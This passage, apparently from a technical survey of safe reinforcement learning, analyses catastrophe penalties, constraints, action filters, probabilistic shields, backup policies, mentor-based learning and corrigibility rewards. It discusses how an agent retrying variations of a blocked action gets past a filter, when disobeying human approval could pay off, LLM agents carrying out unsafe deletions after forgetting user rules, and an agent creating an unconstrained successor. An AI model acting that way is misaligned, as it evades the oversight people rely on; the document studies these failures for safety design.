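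Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. Their agent learns a model of the dynamics and trains partly on ten-step predictions. It matched or beat the rewards of several methods that learn without a model, with far fewer safety violations during training. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. The theorem does not cover these agents because it requires them to assume the worst case among the model's predictions. Thomas and colleagues found this too cautious and used the average instead.

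### Why randomness breaks the proof

In the proof, a safe action allows the agent to avoid failure forever, and an unsafe action makes failure certain within H steps. Most actions in a random environment do neither. For example, an action might raise the risk of failure from 1% to 3%, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension that they did not test. They call an action p-safe if the best policy from there on has an eventual risk below p. They then assume that every other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. Under these assumptions, a large enough C makes the agent choose p-safe actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition is

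C > (1 − q × γᴴ)/(q × γᴴ − p).

The denominator must be positive, so q must be larger than p. This is possible if there is a gap between the risks of good and bad actions. For example, if every action has either an eventual risk below 1% or at least a 50% chance of failure within ten steps, C must be above 1.24 at γ = 0.99. Thomas and colleagues write that q can't be larger than p, but if that were true, the formula could never be used.

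Even then, the result doesn't bound the risk over the whole episode, because the agent can repeatedly take a risk of nearly p, as the replanning robot did with its limit of 0.3. Under a hazard floor, every policy eventually fails, so no action is p-safe and the extension gives no guarantee.

### A penalty as a price for risk

When every action carries some risk, the penalty determines how much more reward an agent must expect before it accepts more risk. An agent with a penalty of 1,000 will accept an extra 1% chance of catastrophe for any gain above 10.

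Suppose the delivery robot can also work fast, earning 1 per step with a hazard of 0.0001. Fast work adds 0.2 to the reward and 0.00009 to the hazard, so it is worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 0.2/0.00009, or about 2,222. This loss is the penalty plus the reward the robot would have earned in the remaining steps. The robot can also park, which earns nothing and has no risk. Working backwards from the last of 10,000 steps gives the best policy for each penalty.

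| Penalty | Best policy | Risk | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Careful, then fast for the last 2,500 steps | 0.28 | 7,833 |
| 1,000 | Careful, then fast for the last 1,460 steps | 0.21 | 7,796 |
| 2,223 to 79,999 | Careful throughout | 0.095 | 7,613 |
| Above 80,000 | Parked throughout | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot is careful at first because it has a lot of future reward to lose. Discounting removes much of this caution. At γ = 0.99, the remaining reward is never worth more than 100, so without a penalty the robot works fast throughout, and its risk of catastrophe is 0.63.

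Raising the penalty within the range from 2,223 to 79,999 changes nothing. If parking is impossible, careful work is the least hazardous option, and no penalty can reduce the risk below 0.095. Engineers who want less risk have to give the agent a safer option, such as a mentor it can hand over to. A method called Golden Handcuffs combines a mentor with an imagined penalty.

### The minmax penalty

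Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a penalty for random environments. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may be far from zero. Their penalty has the size

(r_max − r_min) × D/K,

where the range of rewards includes 0. D is the diameter, the longest average time that any policy takes to end the episode from any state. K is the controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the risk. For each pair of policies, one finds the state from which their probabilities of failure differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences. Pairs with equal risk everywhere have to be left out, although the published definition includes them, because otherwise two equally safe routes would make K zero and the penalty infinite.

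The formula makes the penalty large enough that extra task reward can't make up for extra risk. A policy that is not the safest has, from some state, a risk at least K above the minimum. It can earn at most (r_max − r_min) × D in extra task reward. If K times the penalty exceeds that, the riskier policy can't be optimal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this is false in general. It holds in their simplest example, where the agent loses 1 per step and can reach the goal in two steps or the unsafe state in one, so the penalty must be above 2. Suppose instead that the agent can reach either the goal or the unsafe state in one step, and there is a 100-step corridor elsewhere in the environment. The corridor raises D to about 100, but any penalty above 1 is enough.

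On long episodes, the formula can give a much larger penalty than necessary. For the delivery robot without parking, D is about 9,500 steps. Two policies that differ only in their speed at the first step have risks that differ by about 0.00008, so K is at most about 0.00008. The formula then gives a penalty of about 117 million, although a penalty of 2,223 already produces the safest policy.

In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid calculating D and K. Their algorithm bases the penalty on the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far, which amounts to setting K to 1. This is right for a deterministic environment, but in a random one the penalty may be too small.

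The first test used a grid where the agent starts next to lava and, with some probability, makes a random move instead of the one it chose. As this probability rose from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.5, the algorithm learned larger penalties and the agent took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often. If there are four possible moves, the risk of entering the lava on the first step alone is about 6% when the probability of a random move is 0.25 and 12.5% when it is 0.5, whatever the penalty.

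Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in at most 1,000 steps, with every collision ending the episode. Over ten training runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures but lower rewards than two constraint-based methods with a cost limit of zero. The constraint-based methods had learned fast, risky routes, so a trained policy can violate a constraint that is explicit in the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that their own agents are very risk-averse.

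### When a larger safety weight also raises the temptation

Some designs reward safe behaviour at every step instead of penalising catastrophe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent receives five rewards, in decreasing order of weight, for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

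For a single decision, a large enough weight on waiting guarantees that the agent waits, but over many steps, disobeying now might bring higher rewards later. Let M be the largest total reward possible in one step. The rewards of two futures can differ by at most 2M per step, or 2Mγ/(1 − γ) in total with discount factor γ. Nayebi's proof requires the immediate advantage of waiting to be larger than this total.

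Each unit added to α₁, the weight on waiting, raises that advantage by 2. But future steps also reward waiting, so M grows too, and the possible gain from disobedience rises by 2γ/(1 − γ). The two rise equally fast at γ = 0.5. Nayebi therefore notes that no increase in α₁ alone is enough when γ is 0.5 or more. At γ = 0.99, the advantage would have to be more than 198M, but it can't exceed 2M.

The theorem's full conditions are even stricter, because they impose the same requirement on the reward for avoiding irreversible effects, whose advantage is smaller than its weight, α₄. Since M is more than four times α₄, this condition can hold only for γ below 1/9, where an episode with a random ending lasts little more than one step on average. Raising α₁ makes the condition harder to meet, because it raises M but not α₄.

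Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is high. Clipping every step's reward to the same range doesn't help, because it shrinks the immediate advantage along with the future gain. A designer would need to show that one disobedient step can't change later rewards by much.

A low γ also weakens Nayebi's bound on the probability of any failure in T steps. The bound multiplies the agent's learning and planning errors by the sum of γ⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to T − 1, which exceeds a billion for a ten-step episode at γ = 0.1.

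### Problems in training

The calculations so far assume that training finds the best policy. A large penalty makes that policy harder to find, because the agent has to estimate the average effect of a rare, heavily penalized event. Suppose a policy has a risk of 0.001 per episode and the penalty is 100,000. The average penalty is 100 per episode, but estimating it with a standard error of 10 takes about 100,000 episodes. If the risk is 0.0001, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 training episodes contain no catastrophe, in which case the agent learns nothing from the penalty, whatever its size.

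*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) warns that large penalty weights can also destabilise learning by making policy updates too large. It proposes dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty weight. This keeps the updates moderate without changing the best policy, but at λ = 1,000 the task reward has a weight of only about 0.001.

Many popular algorithms also reward the agent for acting randomly, with a strength called the temperature, to help it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this reward, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy perfectly safe, even in a deterministic environment, because the policy gives every action some probability. A larger penalty makes dangerous actions rarer, but if one is available at every step and the agent takes it with probability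 0.0001, its risk over 10,000 steps is still 0.63.

An action's probability falls by a factor of e each time its estimated value drops by the temperature. Making a dangerous action ten times rarer therefore requires lowering its estimated value by 2.3 times the temperature. A small penalty achieves this if the failure immediately follows the action. But if the penalty applies only to the failure, the minimum penalty needed grows exponentially with the longest possible delay between the two. Engineers can avoid this problem by having the finished agent always take its most probable action. In a deterministic environment, this agent is perfectly safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value.

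A higher temperature can also make that version more robust, because it steers the agent away from places where few actions are safe. In one experiment, a simulated pendulum earned more for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle it could not hold, and received a penalty of 90 if it tipped past 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright and withstood stronger disturbances. Each test used 100 episodes, so even zero failures would show only that the risk is at most 3%, with 95% confidence.

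In a second experiment, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy positions. At higher temperatures, some training runs produced a robot that was very safe but did no work, like the parked delivery robot. It stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

### Penalty or probability limit

An explicit constraint sets the tolerated risk, such as "at most 0.05 over 10,000 steps", and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest task reward within that limit. No single penalty reliably produces this result for the delivery robot. The risk is 0.095 with a penalty just below 80,000 and 0 with a penalty just above it. At exactly 80,000, working carefully throughout and parking from the start score equally. The robot can meet the limit by working carefully for 5,129 steps and then parking, which earns 4,000 on average. Working carefully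 throughout 52.5% of episodes and parking from the start in the rest gives the same risk and average reward.

*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. It gives the example of a system with two choices, where the best policy within the risk limit takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it from 0 to 1 gives the same penalised reward, so an algorithm that maximises this reward may return an unsafe policy.

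*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, adds that a penalty weight doesn't express the limit the engineers care about. Training with a poorly chosen weight therefore solves the wrong problem, and each new attempt takes a full training run. The right weight changes from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the one with the fewest violations that did not clearly reduce the reward. The chosen weight was 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another. Doubling all the task rewards halves the relative effect of a fixed penalty but doesn't change a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

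The most common constraint-based algorithms still use a penalty internally, raising it when the measured risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this learned penalty can oscillate, and that the policy breaks the limit if the penalty adjusts too slowly and becomes overcautious if it adjusts too strongly. For the delivery robot, the penalty would hover around 80,000 while the policy switched between working and parking. The average risk over training could meet the limit even though the final policy had a risk of 0.095.

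A constraint also reveals when no policy can meet the limit. If the robot can't park, no policy has a risk as low as 0.05. An exact solver then reports that there is no solution, and an algorithm that learns the penalty keeps raising it. Training with a fixed penalty produces a policy with a risk of 0.095 and gives no warning that the limit can't be met.

A fixed penalty remains a good choice in a deterministic environment with a known H, where any value safely above the threshold works. It also suits losses with a real price. If a crash destroys a $2,000 drone and harms nobody, a penalty of that amount makes the agent weigh the risk as the drone's owner would.

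## Changing the system so that risk stops accumulating

If every policy available to an agent is too dangerous, a better penalty or constraint won't help, so engineers have to change the system. They can block dangerous actions, give the agent a backup controller, or let it ask a person for help. Some of these changes only slow the growth of risk, while others can stop it under certain conditions.

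### Filters with a fixed miss rate

A filter that catches 99% of dangerous actions lowers the example agent's hazard per step from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The agent's risk over 10,000 steps falls from 63% to about 1%, but it still reaches 63% after a million steps.

| Horizon (steps) | Risk without a filter | Filter catches 99% | Filter catches 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
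| 1,000,000 | almost 1 | 0.63 | 0.010 |
| 100,000,000 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.63 |

A filter with a fixed miss rate therefore extends the safe horizon but doesn't remove the limit. Two filters that each catch 99% of dangerous actions would together catch 99.99% if their misses were independent. But if a fifth of the actions that get past one filter also get past the other, the hazard is 0.0000002 per step, and the risk over a million steps is 18%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

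The filter's benefit also depends on what the agent does after a block. If the agent tries ten variations of a blocked action, and the filter misses each with probability 0.01, at least one gets through 9.6% of the time. The filter then reduces the hazard by a factor of about ten instead of 100.

Suppose instead that the filter safely shuts the agent down for good the first time it blocks an action. The agent's first dangerous action gets through with probability 0.01; otherwise, the filter blocks it and the episode ends. The risk is then at most 1% over any horizon, though the agent works for only about 10,000 steps on average. If people restart the agent after every block, the risk accumulates again.

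### Agents that forget safety instructions

Shen and colleagues also tested a filter for the forgetful language-model agents described earlier. Their 103 scenarios involve tasks such as email, finance and file management. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to back up a data file and then delete it. After 84 messages about unrelated subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. In a matched version, the user also repeats the instruction about the backup.

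The main measure counts a case only if the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule and unsafely when the user does not. GPT-5.5 did this in 11.5% of cases (95% interval: 6.4% to 17.1%). Rates for six other models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

The safeguard, STAR-Guard, uses a language model to find lasting safety rules in each user message and store them. When a later task matches a stored rule, STAR-Guard adds the rule to the request. Ordinary software then checks every action before it takes effect, blocks forbidden ones, and carries out any missing preparations, such as the backup, before allowing the rest.

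With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and its rate of safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Two other models also had no unsafe completions, but the remaining four still had unsafe completion rates between 0.2% and 7.2%. Shen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

| Safeguard | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
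| Reminder only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Check only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

If the two parts failed independently, only about 0.3% of tasks would have ended unsafely with both in place. But both depend on the same stored rules, so if the language model misses or misreads a rule, both can fail at once. The 1.9% corresponds to two of the 103 scenarios and was the same in all five runs, which suggests that the same two scenarios failed each time.

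Treating the 103 cases as independent, the zero failures for GPT-5.5 are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that faced 100 such tasks would break a rule at least once with probability 0.95. The five repetitions of each scenario add some evidence, but much less than new scenarios would.

The benchmark tests only rules that require one action before another, so it doesn't measure how well STAR-Guard handles outright bans, such as "never delete this log". STAR-Guard's formal guarantee covers only rules that it has correctly extracted, matched to the task and translated into a check.

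### Shields with a risk budget

With a model of the dangers, a shield can limit the risk of the whole episode instead of judging each action separately. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a budget that the agent carries from state to state. The budget starts at the tolerated risk for the episode. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every state that might come next, subject to two rules:

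- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from there. An unsafe state therefore needs a budget of 1.

Under these rules, the replanning robot can no longer start every plan with a fresh limit of 0.3. If the first obstacle has a collision risk of 0.2, it has a risk budget of 0.125 left after passing that obstacle, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

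This budget is a danger score with c = 0, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting budget. As in the earlier coin-flip example, this bound limits only the average risk, and the robot may still end up on a path where the risk exceeds it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield need not reduce performance. If the minimum risks are exact, the best policy within the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies that meet the limit. If they are slight overestimates, it earns nearly as much, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

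The shield can't reduce risk below a hazard floor. If the delivery robot from the discussion of penalties can't park, no shield can keep it within a risk budget of 0.05.

Tests covered six small simulated tasks with episodes of 40 to 1,000 steps and risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one, the agent had to cross a bridge over lava, and 4% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training and testing. Two standard constraint-based methods also appeared to learn to stay within the limits, but neither earned a good reward on every task. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man. Its safety model left out the coins, which don't affect the danger, but still had more than 100,000 states.

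All of this requires a finite model with correct probabilities for every move that affects safety. Suppose the model's probability for any event in the next step can be wrong by up to η. The expected budget can then rise by up to η per step, so the bound over T steps becomes the starting budget plus ηT. With a starting budget of 0.05 and η = 0.00001, the bound is 0.15 after 10,000 steps and reaches 1 after 95,000, at which point it guarantees nothing.

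### Backup policies during learning

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics of its environment has to learn them without causing a catastrophe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) gives such an agent a cautious backup policy, trained in a simulator or on old recordings. The agent builds a model of its environment from experience and estimates how uncertain that model is.

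Before each action, the software adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes this action and then hands over to the backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy acts instead. The estimate includes a penalty for every state and action where the model is uncertain, so the backup policy intervenes less often as the model improves.

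The agent also practises inside its own model. A practice run ends when the backup policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would have collected from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup policy when it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting poorly understood states encourages it to explore.

In one experiment, a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Training on the real car, which Wendl and colleagues repeated five times, roughly doubled the reward earned by the backup policy and kept the measured cost within the limit. The method also kept within its cost limits in simulated tasks, including one where the agent saw only camera images.

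According to their safety theorem, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. As written, the rule doesn't ensure this when the cost comes from a rare catastrophe, even if the agent has a perfect model. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1, the budget is 0.3, a risky action has a hazard of 0.29 and the backup policy is completely safe. Until a catastrophe happens, the cost so far is zero, so the rule keeps permitting the risky action. An agent that takes it at every step has an expected discounted cost of about 0.97 at γ = 0.99.

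This rule has the same flaw as the replanning robot, because it reduces the budget for harm that has occurred but not for risks that turned out well. Shrinking the budget with each risk, as the shield does, would correct this. The original rule is better suited to quantities that build up gradually, such as time spent too close to an obstacle, because they use up the budget before they become large.

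Risk also accumulates from one training episode to the next. The proof assumes that the agent is reset after every episode, which is realistic for a toy car but not for a system that can do permanent damage. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

### Asking a mentor for help

Without resets, an agent can't learn about danger by trial and error. In the learning problem Plaut and colleagues study, it can ask a mentor instead. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent never finds out how dangerous an action was.

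If μₜ(a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action a at step t, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's survival probabilities is

gap = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(agent's action),

where both products run over the same T inputs. The aim is for the total gap and the share of steps with a question both to approach zero as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues assume that old advice is useful in similar situations. If the agent applies advice about one input to another, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs. But they prove that even under this assumption, the worst-case gap approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

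The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, but advice about one section gives no information about any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1 and the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The wrong action then has a hazard of 0.000025 on average and 0.00005 at most. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses wrong in half of the others, its average hazard is about 0.000011. Its chance of surviving a million steps is roughly one in 75,000.

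More sections don't always make the problem harder, because L limits how quickly the danger can rise within each one. With a million sections, the wrong action never has a hazard above 0.0000005, so an agent that is wrong at every step still survives with probability at least 0.61. The worst case has more sections than the agent can ask about, but few enough that mistakes are still dangerous.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. A class is simple enough if it has finite Littlestone dimension, which means that some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on it, whatever the order of the inputs. Finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in small regions.

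The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and usually picks one at random according to these weights. At random times, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the answer. It also asks whenever the mentor has never shown the proposed action for a sufficiently similar input.

The weights limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The total extra risk is at most the number of mistakes × L × the largest distance that counts as similar. For a longer run, the algorithm uses a stricter similarity standard and asks more questions in total, though on a smaller share of the steps. The gap can therefore shrink as T grows, even though risk can only accumulate within a single run.

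The similarity assumption is essential. Plaut and colleagues show that if any departure from the mentor's action were certain to be fatal, even a simple policy class would not help.

### Irreversible environments and fallible mentors

An agent may need to do a job as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the method to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. In the paper's example of the difficulty, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell them apart without asking for help.

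The agent's shortfall is the difference between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start. An agent that has ruined its future therefore gets no credit for doing the best it can afterward. The proof first shows that the agent's chances of reaching various states differ from the mentor's by at most the total extra risk from the catastrophe problem. The shortfall is then at most T + 1 times that total. If the total extra risk approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per step.

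The speed of this improvement depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The following figures use the growth rates in the theorem and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Questions in a million steps | Increase in T that halves the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 10 | 530,000 | 4 million times |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks about more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure the similarity of states perfectly and be given the class of possible mentor policies, and part of the computation requires a lot of computing power. They suggest that an initial set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions.

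The algorithm also needs to know T in advance. The paper proposes a standard workaround, restarting the algorithm with a doubled horizon each time the old one runs out. In ordinary learning, early losses become negligible on average, but a risk of catastrophe taken in the first phase remains part of the total, so the gap no longer approaches zero. Engineers can still keep the gap below a chosen tolerance by making the first phase long enough, because the extra risk shrinks from each phase to the next and has a finite sum.

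A small gap also doesn't show that the mentor or the agent is safe. A mentor with a hazard of 0.00001 per step survives 10,000 steps with probability 0.90, and an agent within 0.02 of that survives with probability at least 0.88. Over a million steps, the mentor's survival probability is about 0.00005, so even an agent that always fails has a gap of almost zero. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper and suggest avoiding high-stakes applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

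### Golden Handcuffs

An agent that copies a mentor has little chance of outperforming the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead describes an agent that pursues reward on its own and hands control to a mentor when it enters an unfamiliar situation.

The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Unlike a terminal penalty, this loss never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. Whenever the average discounted reward it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random times for longer stretches, which lets the agent learn from strategies it would not have tried.

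The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any event E that has never happened, some program behaves exactly as the world has so far until E happens, then gives a reward of −L forever. Past observations can't rule this program out. If the agent assigns it a probability of 0.001 after E, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − 0.001 × (L + 1). An L of 1,999 lowers this bound to −1, which is enough to trigger a handover.

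In general, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, the agent never performs an action that completes E unless a mentor has already done so. The horizon does not appear in this condition. If mentors never take a certain kind of catastrophic action, and a short program can recognise it, the agent's hazard from that kind of action is exactly zero.

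The cost of this guarantee rises quickly with the length of the description. Every extra bit doubles the required L, so a 50-bit description needs an L of at least 10¹⁵, even if C is zero. A larger L also permits more handovers. Their expected number is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives the true environment. If the environment takes 100 bits to describe, L = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 7 million handovers. It doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it grows in proportion to L.

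The random handovers never stop, though they become rarer. With the published schedule and γ = 0.99, a mentor's turn around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the average wait before the next turn is 100 steps. At that stage, mentors are in charge about 70% of the time, and their share drops below 10% only after about 50 billion steps. In return, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps.

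The agent inherits whatever risk the mentors take. The number of steps under mentor control grows without limit, so if each of those steps has at least some fixed positive probability of catastrophe, catastrophe is still certain eventually. Also, once a dangerous event E has happened often enough under mentors, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

The restrictions on the agent protect against new kinds of dangerous action, but they don't remove the background risk of ordinary actions in a random environment. If mentors routinely drive on a road where every step has a hazard of 0.0001, driving there is not novel, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent doing the same.

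No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, because it would have to consider all possible programs. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments. They also warn that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may miss achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It could also create a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.
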